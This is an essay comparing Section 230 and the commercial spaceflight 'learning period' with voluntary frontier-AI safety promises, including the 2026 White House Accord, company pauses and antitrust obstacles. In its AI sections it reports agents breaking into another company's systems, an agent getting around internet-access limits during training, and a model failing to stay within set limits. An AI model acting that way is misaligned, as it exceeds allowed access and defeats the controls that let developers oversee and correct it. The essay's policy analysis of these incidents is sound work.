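In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York had to decide whether an online service was more like a publisher or a distributor. CompuServe carried a newsletter written by an outside firm and did not review issues before subscribers could read them. The court treated CompuServe as a distributor and ruled in its favor because the company had no reason to know about the disputed statements.

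Prodigy, a rival service, screened and edited messages on its bulletin boards and advertised that it controlled what appeared there. In 1994 an unidentified user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. (Two of the firm's founders later pleaded guilty to fraud.) In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state court ruled that Prodigy's efforts to control content made it a publisher.

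Suppose a service's users post 1,000 libels. Under these two rulings, a service that deleted 990 of them could owe damages for the other ten, while a service that read nothing would owe nothing until somebody complained. Norvik, the battery company, had the same kind of incentive to dissolve its safety team.

### Section 230 and Zeran v. AOL

Congress responded in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Under it, courts may not treat a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided, and the service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable.

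Congress wrote in the text that it wanted to remove "disincentives" to blocking and filtering technology and to keep the internet's market free of federal and state regulation. These aims can conflict. Protecting a service when it removes material encourages it to police itself, but protecting it for what it leaves up helps a service that never removes anything as much as a careful one that misses ten libels. Congress asked for very little in return, though since 1998 services have had to tell new customers that they can buy parental controls.

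The protection has no end date. It has exceptions, including federal criminal law and copyright. In 2018 Congress added one for sex trafficking, saying that some websites had been "reckless".

A case about a prank made the protection much wider than the problem in *Stratton Oakmont* required. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, somebody posted a message on AOL advertising T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at the number of Kenneth Zeran, who ran a business from his home in Seattle. Zeran called AOL, which promised to remove the message, but new ones kept appearing. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

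Zeran sued AOL for negligence. He argued that Section 230 protected services only from liability as publishers, so AOL could still be liable as a distributor once he had told it about the messages. In *Zeran v. America Online*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) rejected this argument. He reasoned that a distributor is just one kind of publisher, and that liability after a complaint would defeat the law's purpose. A service with millions of messages could not investigate every complaint, so it would delete whatever anyone objected to. It would also stop searching for bad material, because anything it found would count as knowledge and make it easier to sue.

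Wilkinson noted that whoever wrote a libel would still be accountable, but nobody had identified who wrote these messages. Other courts adopted his reading. In *Doe v. AOL*, for example, Florida judges relied on it to dismiss a claim that AOL was liable as a distributor.

FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that Wilkinson went well beyond the statute by finding a broad aim of promoting free speech in a provision that Congress wrote to encourage screening. A narrower ruling could have treated Prodigy like CompuServe, so that neither would be liable for a libel it didn't know about. Wilkinson's worry about searching would remain, since a service that searches would learn of more libels and could be liable for more of them. But lawmakers could address that by giving a service a fixed time to act on what it finds.

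### What the platforms built and what they neglected

Platforms learned to regulate themselves in many ways. Facebook's early moderators worked from about a page of rules, according to *The New Governors* (2018), by the legal scholar Kate Klonick. The largest platforms now have long public rulebooks, software that recognises banned images, thousands of human reviewers and appeal procedures. In 2020 Facebook set up an outside board that can overturn its decisions on individual posts.

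In *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019), Jeff Kosseff, another legal scholar, credits Section 230 with making this kind of business possible. A site that publishes a million restaurant reviews cannot check them all, and without protection it might publish none. Klonick's interviews suggest that the immunity allowed platforms to moderate, but that they did so because they believed in certain norms about speech, felt some responsibility to the public and needed to keep users who would leave a site full of abuse.

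If she is right, we should expect platforms to do less about harms that don't drive away users or advertisers. In 2018 Facebook admitted it had not done enough to stop people from using it to incite violence in Myanmar, where the army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya from their homes. Rohingya plaintiffs sued, claiming Facebook's algorithms had spread hateful posts. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2026 that Section 230 protected the company. The judges also criticised the law's reach. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (2026) attacks that criticism as judicial activism, because the lower court had dismissed the case as filed too late and never mentioned Section 230.

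Children are another example. Instagram requires users to be at least 13, but The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that an internal document from its owner, Meta, showed 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps. Another internal document discussed recruiting "tweens" to win over teenagers. Even Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), which warns against holding Meta liable for its design, accepts that the company put growth ahead of its users' safety.

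Copyright offers a rough comparison because Section 230 doesn't cover it. A 1998 law protects platforms from copyright claims only if they meet certain conditions, such as removing infringing material when the owner complains. In 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion, and later that year YouTube introduced the system now called Content ID, which compares uploaded videos with copies that owners supply. The threat of liability didn't stop YouTube from regulating itself, and probably led it to do so sooner.

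The comparison is imperfect because nobody can supply a reference copy of every possible libel. Platforms that fear lawsuits may also remove too much, as Wilkinson predicted. After Congress opened platforms to claims over sex trafficking in 2018, the classified-advertising site Craigslist closed its entire personals section, although most of the ads there presumably had nothing to do with trafficking.

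Some critics therefore want protection to depend on how platforms behave. In 2017 the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes proposed limiting it to services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses. The US Department of Justice later proposed denying it to "truly bad actors", arguing that Congress meant it as an incentive for good Samaritans. Either change would bring the law closer to the theory that protection encourages self-regulation, because a platform that did nothing would lose its protection.

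### When juries began to hear the cases

For years, Section 230 ended most lawsuits against platforms before a jury could hear them. Lawyers for young users found a way around it by treating an app as a product with a dangerous design. They blamed the endless feed, autoplaying videos and notifications that draw users back, regardless of what any post contained. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a lawsuit over TikTok's recommendations proceed, according to International Business Times UK's *Federal Court Rejects Meta and TikTok Immunity*. In late 2025 a California judge, Carolyn Kuhl, allowed the design claims to go to trial in Los Angeles.

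The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said compulsive use had contributed to her depression and distress about her body. According to The Indian Express' *Social media addiction trial* (2026), Kuhl told jurors to decide whether the harm came from other people's posts, which Section 230 covers, or from the companies' own design choices. Meta pointed to Kaley's difficult home life, but she had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*.

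On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, a majority of the jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn users. They awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. Meta's share, $4.2 million, equals about forty minutes of its 2025 profits.

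Other cases posed a larger threat. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking state laws that protect children. In August a judge there added $567 million, mostly for treating young people, according to WLRN's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). He also told Meta to try to develop software within two years that could identify users under 13. But he thought it would be unfair to order Meta to verify children's ages when its competitors did not have to. A court can usually bind only the companies in the case before it, so this kind of liability doesn't stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones.

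That August, Meta agreed in its largest settlement to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every American state and territory and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. It will owe $5 billion of this only if the states reach similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Like the western steamboat owners who wanted licences for everyone's engineers, Meta may have wanted its rivals to bear the same costs.

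Despite these sums, the courts are still deciding what Section 230 protects. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, and in July Meta appealed. In August the Ninth Circuit let more than 3,000 federal cases continue, ruling that Section 230 gives a company a defence against liability but no right to avoid being sued. Hamit (2026) reports in *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits* that the lower court had barred some claims about design but not others. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether that was right, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*.

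Defenders of Section 230 doubt that anyone can separate design from content, since an endless feed holds people's attention only if they want to see what is in it. They also worry about smaller services, because companies of every size will now have to fight long and expensive lawsuits before a court dismisses them, as Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. Meta can afford that, but a volunteer-run forum probably can't. Losing the protection could therefore leave the market to the companies whose conduct prompted the lawsuits.

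It is too early to know whether liability has made any platform better at judging harm. A Meta spokesperson said in October that the company had been building safety tools for more than a decade, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The settlements may also limit what other companies learn. Settling keeps executives from testifying and internal documents from becoming public, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). Meta settled with the states the day after the head of Instagram testified and before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could testify. By early November the companies had settled or otherwise avoided every later trial in the Los Angeles series.

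### Eight years to learn about spaceflight

In 2004 a small private craft called SpaceShipOne carried a pilot to the edge of space. Congress expected paying passengers to follow soon, and that December it passed the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period*, Congress wanted to avoid stifling a new industry and to wait until enough flights had shown what rules the industry might need. It allowed eight years for this "learning period".

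The FAA kept its power to license launches and protect people on the ground, and it could set qualifications for crews. But it generally could not tell a company how to build or run a spacecraft to protect the people inside. Instead, passengers had to give informed consent after the company told them that the flight was risky and that the government had not certified the spacecraft as safe. Several states, including Florida and Texas, also limit a passenger's right to sue a company that has given the required warnings.

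Congress left one exception, which lets the FAA restrict or prohibit a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone, or has contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of doing so. The FAA therefore usually cannot act until there has been at least a near miss.

The eight years turned into twenty-three:

| Congress acted in | As part of | Learning period to end in |
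|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | The original Act | December 2012 |
| February 2012 | An FAA funding and policy law | October 2015 |
| September 2015 | A short FAA extension | Spring 2016 |
| November 2015 | A commercial space law | October 2023 |
| September 2023 to May 2024 | A stopgap budget and further short extensions | May 2024 |
| May 2024 | An FAA funding and policy law | January 2025 |
| December 2024 | The annual defence law | January 2028 |

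The first extension was easy to defend. Companies took much longer than expected to build their spacecraft, so by 2012 there was almost no experience to learn from. Virgin Galactic and Blue Origin did not begin carrying passengers on short flights to space until 2021, the year SpaceX first took a private crew into orbit. The later extensions are harder to justify by a lack of experience. SpaceNews reports that the industry kept saying it had too little experience to develop practices the FAA could base rules on, and that the 2024 extension was one of its priorities.

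Companies did learn from their worst accident. In 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The co-pilot had unlocked the movable tail too early. Federal investigators blamed the builder, Scaled Composites, for failing to guard against a single human error, and Virgin Galactic added a device to prevent the mistake. The learning period did not exempt the company from that investigation, and the failure could not be hidden. So the accident fits the developmental argument at least as well as the theory that companies learn because they are left unregulated.

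No passenger had died on a commercial spaceflight by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. That is encouraging, but companies had flown people only a few dozen times. Even if each flight had a 7 percent chance of a fatal accident, there would be about a 5 percent chance of completing 40 flights without one.

### RAND's review

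Congress wanted to know before the 2023 deadline whether the industry was ready for safety rules, so in 2015 it ordered an independent review. The FAA hired the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to do it. For *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, Ligor, Miller and colleagues (2023) interviewed people from companies, government and standards bodies. They looked at whether companies had adopted voluntary standards, whether the industry had met the FAA's indicators of readiness, and which areas might now need rules.

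Standards bodies had published 20 standards related to commercial spaceflight, according to Behind the Black's *Report recommends Congress allow full regulation of commercial human spaceflight*, but companies had not adopted them in a consistent way that outsiders could verify. Each company had its own safety practices, which might or might not follow the standards, and treated them as trade secrets. Companies also used very different designs, which made common standards harder to write. A rule for a capsule that lands by parachute may make no sense for a craft that glides to a runway.

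Ligor and colleagues could not measure progress on many of the FAA's indicators because some were too vague and companies kept the relevant data private. The FAA had also set no targets, so even complete data would not have shown whether the industry was ready. Their interviewees struggled to name a clear point at which the learning period should end. Most thought some parts of the business might be ready for rules while others were not.

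Even so, Ligor and colleagues recommended letting the learning period expire rather than extending it again. They also recommended continuing to develop voluntary standards, setting up committees in which the industry would help write rules, and giving the FAA more resources. They did not recommend particular rules or say when the FAA should issue them. The FAA paid for the review and would gain power from its main recommendation, but the review also criticized the FAA's own indicators, which suggests that its conclusions were not simply chosen to suit the agency.

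The secrecy also weakens the case for informed consent. Two of the researchers wrote that passengers may not have enough information to judge how safe a flight is (Inside Outer Space, *Report flags safety of commercial space travel*). A passenger who signs a form saying that the flight could kill her knows there is a risk, but without the company's test results she can't tell whether it is closer to one in 50 or one in 5,000, or whether a competitor is safer.

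The FAA had said that no extension of the learning period was necessary and that both it and the industry were ready to move on, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight* (2024). Congress extended the period anyway. The FAA had asked a committee for recommendations by October 2024, but the committee had still not published its report in January 2025.

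Even if the learning period ends in January 2028, rules will probably not follow for some time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, the FAA estimated in 2024 that if the period lapsed at the start of 2025, final rules would take effect around April 2028. At the same pace, rules begun in January 2028 would take effect around April 2031. Meanwhile, the government aims to raise American capacity to 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030. To that end, the FAA proposed changes to licensing, flight aborts and re-entry in October and November 2026, and it plans a "major regulatory overhaul" in 2027, according to *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley.

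### Which reprieve worked better?

Neither law defined a mature industry. In 1996 Congress found that internet services were already flourishing with little regulation and took that as a reason to leave them alone. Nothing in Section 230 depends on a company's size or age. About 40 million people used the internet when Wilkinson decided Zeran's case, and Meta alone now has more than 3.5 billion users. Congress wanted spaceflight companies to gain experience, but it set the period in years rather than a number of flights, so eight years could pass with hardly any flights.

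The spaceflight reprieve is easier to defend because of who bears the risk and how quickly harm becomes visible. The passengers are adults who chose to fly, some of the company's own people may be aboard, and a fatal accident would be on the news within minutes. The claims against Meta concerned children, and the Rohingya villagers had no say in how Facebook ranked its posts. Online harm may also build up over years, and people can reasonably disagree about its cause, so a platform can spend a decade learning how to hold a child's attention before anyone outside the company sees the evidence.

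The end date also helped by making Congress reexamine the spaceflight industry and ask for the evidence that Ligor and colleagues collected. Section 230 has no end date, and Congress has changed it only in pieces. Courts have been narrowing it for several years, as Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) complains, and companies now have to guess which features a jury will treat as product design. When platforms had to answer for their products, they faced thousands of lawsuits at once.

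But if Congress keeps extending a deadline, an industry can benefit from staying unready. The spaceflight companies won more time by arguing that they lacked the experience to settle on good practices. A company that published its safety record and proved that it followed common standards would have weakened that argument and brought regulation closer. Nobody has shown that companies delayed for this reason, and their different designs and trade secrets may explain the slow progress. Congress could have removed this incentive by ending the protection after a set number of passenger flights, or by requiring companies to share their safety data while it lasted.

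## Frontier AI: voluntary promises and the capacity to keep them

Congress passed a statute to give spaceflight companies time to mature. It has passed no such statute for frontier AI developers. Federal officials have mostly asked them for voluntary promises, first under President Biden in 2023 and again under President Trump in 2026. The value of those promises depends partly on whether the developers are able to keep them.

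### Mature companies in an immature industry

The largest developers have plenty of money and skilled staff. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next flagship model from November to January. (Pre-training is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.) He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first. Dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following.

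A company that can do this meets Pettit's conditions for being fit to be held responsible, at least for most of its decisions, so his teenager is a poor comparison. The company's choices matter morally, it employs people who can judge the danger, and it can change its plans when they warn it.

The industry as a whole is less mature. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded a common body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. But the Forum cannot punish a member, and no law requires developers to join. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, could not fine a member either, but an insurer and a regulator backed it.

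Good companies and industry bodies also face a technical problem they cannot solve just by deciding to, because nobody yet knows how to measure and control these models reliably. A conscientious steamboat owner in 1840 had a similar difficulty with his boilers. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI noticed the fault and was able to stop the release, but it could not make the model stay within those limits in time.

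Blame might lead developers to form a body that can discipline them. Blame alone can't produce a test that shows whether a model is safe, though it may prompt companies to spend more looking for one.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to let insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, to share what they learned about risks, and to protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model. The commitments were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

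In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They searched the documents that each of the 16 companies had released by the end of 2024, and gave a point only where those documents showed that the company had acted.

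The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. High scores also do not show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway.

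The scores do show that outsiders often could not tell whether companies had kept their promises, more than a year after most had signed. The White House had not created a way to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggest that companies report their progress after six months.

They also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. Membership may encourage companies to do more, but the members were also among the largest developers and could more easily afford safety teams and long public reports.

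The next promises were more definite. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies by February 2025. Each policy would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Anyone could check whether the policies appeared on time, and several did not. But each company set its own limits and could change them.

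Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change can be defended, since a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But a pledge that applies only when a company is well ahead gives the public little protection in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

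### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that in August the company paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. That summer Anthropic halted its external cyber tests and, for several weeks, suspended its riskier training environments. In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during a training run. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools.

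These pauses were probably expensive, and they show that competition does not rule out all restraint. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to start again. Most of the pauses also followed an embarrassing failure, so they don't show whether the companies had become better at judging danger or were only afraid of another scandal. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence, because it did not follow an accident and new shareholders might well have wanted the model sooner. Even then, Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and outsiders have only the company's account of its reasons.

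In September, Amodei had proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, with the same access as an employee, to check whether it followed its safety rules. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI promised to match it. The proposal resembles the NRC's practice of stationing inspectors at each nuclear plant, except that an NRC inspector works for an agency that can close the plant.

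By November Amodei thought voluntary measures were not enough. He asked Congress to require embedded evaluators, risk assessments before each new round of training, and tests by the government or licensed independent organisations. Under his proposal, a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law," he wrote, in UA.News' translation.

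Amodei had made a similar argument in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warning that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. In only four years, he wrote, models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. OpenAI's own proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, counted the voluntary White House commitments among the building blocks of a national system.

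### Why a company may want restraint only if its rivals share it

Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to delay a release by two months to improve their safeguards. Delaying costs a company $200 million in postponed sales. If only one company delays, it also loses $800 million of business to the other. An accident at either company would hurt both, so each company's delay reduces expected losses by $400 million for itself and $400 million for the other. The table shows what one company gains or loses compared with neither delaying.

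| | Its rival delays | Its rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| It delays | Gains $600 million | Loses $600 million |
| It does not delay | Gains $1.2 billion | No change |

Both companies would be better off if both delayed. But whatever its rival does, each earns more by going ahead, so neither delays. Exchanging promises doesn't solve the problem, because a company that breaks its promise while its rival keeps its own gains $1.2 billion instead of $600 million. Each would want proof that the other had stopped, and embedded evaluators could provide it.

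In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Huamani (2026) quotes the statement in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, an Associated Press report on what happened when the companies' leaders began to discuss slowing down together.

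American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to release products later looks much like an agreement to sell less. Good motives may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

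In his September essay, Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times version of the same report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Six days after the essay appeared, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the former xAI, now part of SpaceX). They claimed that the companies had agreed to slow down and had made the subscriptions less valuable.

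The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, but they do object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". In the example above, a company that slows down alone is at a competitive disadvantage, so individual accountability to customers would probably not be enough. But the subscribers are right to be suspicious of private agreements, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to release models could also agree to keep prices high or write standards that small competitors cannot afford to meet.

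Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, refused to support an antitrust exemption. "No, no, no," he said of the companies' proposals at a hearing on 30 September, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. He did not want the companies to collude, write their own regulations, or say that their products were out of control while escaping responsibility for the harm. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

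Hawley proposed making developers liable when they design agents recklessly. In the example, this could lead both companies to delay without an agreement. If liability raised what a company saves by delaying from $400 million to more than $1 billion, the company would delay whatever its rival did. A law requiring both companies to delay would also work, without either needing permission to talk to the other. An exemption is most useful if Congress does neither, though companies might still need one to share sensitive findings or plan a pause in detail.

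### The White House Accord, clause by clause

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before their release. The White House met the leading developers about it in August but did not publish the rules, and smaller developers were unhappy about this (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

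On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page public document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The signatories begin by stating that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They do not say whom a company must answer to if it fails.

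They then write that they "believe each company should implement" four layers of control. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment for national security risks argues that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever prove that a company had broken a commitment worded this way. That committee's own agreements must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The stronger word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards. The criticism is slightly too harsh, since the signatories also make a promise, though a vague one, when they write near the end that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it.

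**Internal controls.** Under the Accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) during training and use, and ensure that its models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this clause with incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The companies could not yet ensure this, and the Accord contains no test for it and no level of danger at which they must stop. Congress made a similar mistake in 1838, when it told inspectors to certify that boilers were "sound and fit for use" without giving them a test.

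An internal team should check that the controls work and that faults get fixed. Many developers already have safety teams, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so this clause may change little at those companies.

Under the Accord, an independent auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work. The National Law Review describes this as the most interesting part of the Accord, but also as the source of its main weakness. The Accord does not set auditor qualifications, methods or a standard of independence, and companies do not have to publish the results. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as steamboat owners paid their inspectors under the 1838 Act, and it is free to replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

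Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality, or that a developer could hire a firm to assess controls the firm had helped design. She runs a company that sells such audits and could profit from stricter standards, but the gap she describes is clear from the text.

A board committee of independent directors should receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company deals with the problems. This could be valuable when managers want to release a model quickly and would prefer not to hear bad news. At Peach Bottom, INPO's president went to the company's board because the managers would not listen. But the Accord doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious finding, such as whether it has to delay a release.

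The Accord sets no penalty and puts no agency in charge. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he saw "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei, who had just signed it, told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the Accord as a significant step because the leaders of every major American developer had accepted several layers of review. The National Law Review argues in more detail that developers know things about their models that regulators do not, and that a law prescribing particular technical safeguards could soon be out of date. A requirement to have effective controls and let outsiders test them might last longer. That is a good argument for flexible rules, but it doesn't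 show that the rules should be voluntary. Congress could require an audit without deciding which tests the auditor must run. The signatories themselves write that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four steps into law.

The Accord could also help define reasonable care. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign them. The tenants suing Norvik, the battery company, had no usual practice to compare its conduct with. If the six signatories all hire competent auditors, a court may ask why another developer did not.

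### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce these promises?

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that claimed an independent auditor was checking its models when no auditor existed might break the law, even though the Accord itself is not binding. Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that an FTC investigation could turn companies' voluntary safety statements into evidence against them.

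The agency has shown some interest in doing this. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, it has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that allegedly make false claims about them. It has also opened an investigation into several leading developers. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the investigation will compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* adds that consumer-protection liability extends to what a company's autonomous agents do.

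But the FTC would have to show that a statement was false or misleading, which is hard to do when the statement expresses a belief about what companies should do. It also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It can order the company to stop, then seek penalties if the company disobeys.

Enforcing voluntary promises might also lead companies to promise less. A developer that publishes a detailed safety policy gives the FTC more claims to check than one that publishes nothing, so it exposes itself to more scrutiny, as the volunteers in the EPA's nanomaterials programme did. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring every developer to publish the same information.

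### What blame has produced so far

For two months the Accord had no deadlines. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House had set up a task force, which adopted a charter in October. On 3 December its members met the companies and agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review its compliance.

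These dates make the promises easier to check. In January, outsiders can ask each company whether it has an auditor and who that is. But Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover. Each company will also have its own minimum standards, so meeting them may mean different things at different companies.

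Others have begun work on auditing standards. The American accountants' professional body and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, now offer a joint assessment that combines a review of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter. Desai thinks the assessment is promising. It could help a business decide whether to trust an agent, but it was not designed to help a developer's board decide whether to start training a more powerful model. California has also passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

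The pressure on AI companies is unlikely to ease soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in the November 2026 elections. Some may have been thinking more of electricity bills than of dangerous models. But Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many have promised investigations, so AI companies face an increasingly credible threat of regulation, like the one that helped keep nuclear operators in line.

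So far, blame has changed individual companies more than it has organised the industry. Anthropic reassigned engineers and delayed a model, and OpenAI stopped training and shelved a release. The companies have jointly agreed on some dates and on using the Frontier Model Forum as their common channel to the task force. Nuclear operators founded INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island, and all of them joined. About five months after OpenAI's agents broke out, the AI developers had no comparable inspectorate. Microsoft and Amazon, which made promises in 2023, did not sign the Accord, and neither did any Chinese developer.

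The comparison is a little unfair to the AI companies, because nuclear utilities rarely competed for customers and had no reason to fear that customers would sue them for cooperating on safety. The Accord also has no equivalent of the NRC. If an AI auditor finds a serious fault and the company wants to release the model anyway, the auditor can report the fault to the board, but the Accord gives neither the Forum nor the task force the power to stop the release.

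## Frontier AI: reporting laws and the break-ins of 2026

The White House Accord lets developers decide how much to tell the public about their failures. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers to report the most serious ones to an authority. The first real test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. California's law had been in force for six months, but the state said the break-in did not meet the threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

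### What the laws require

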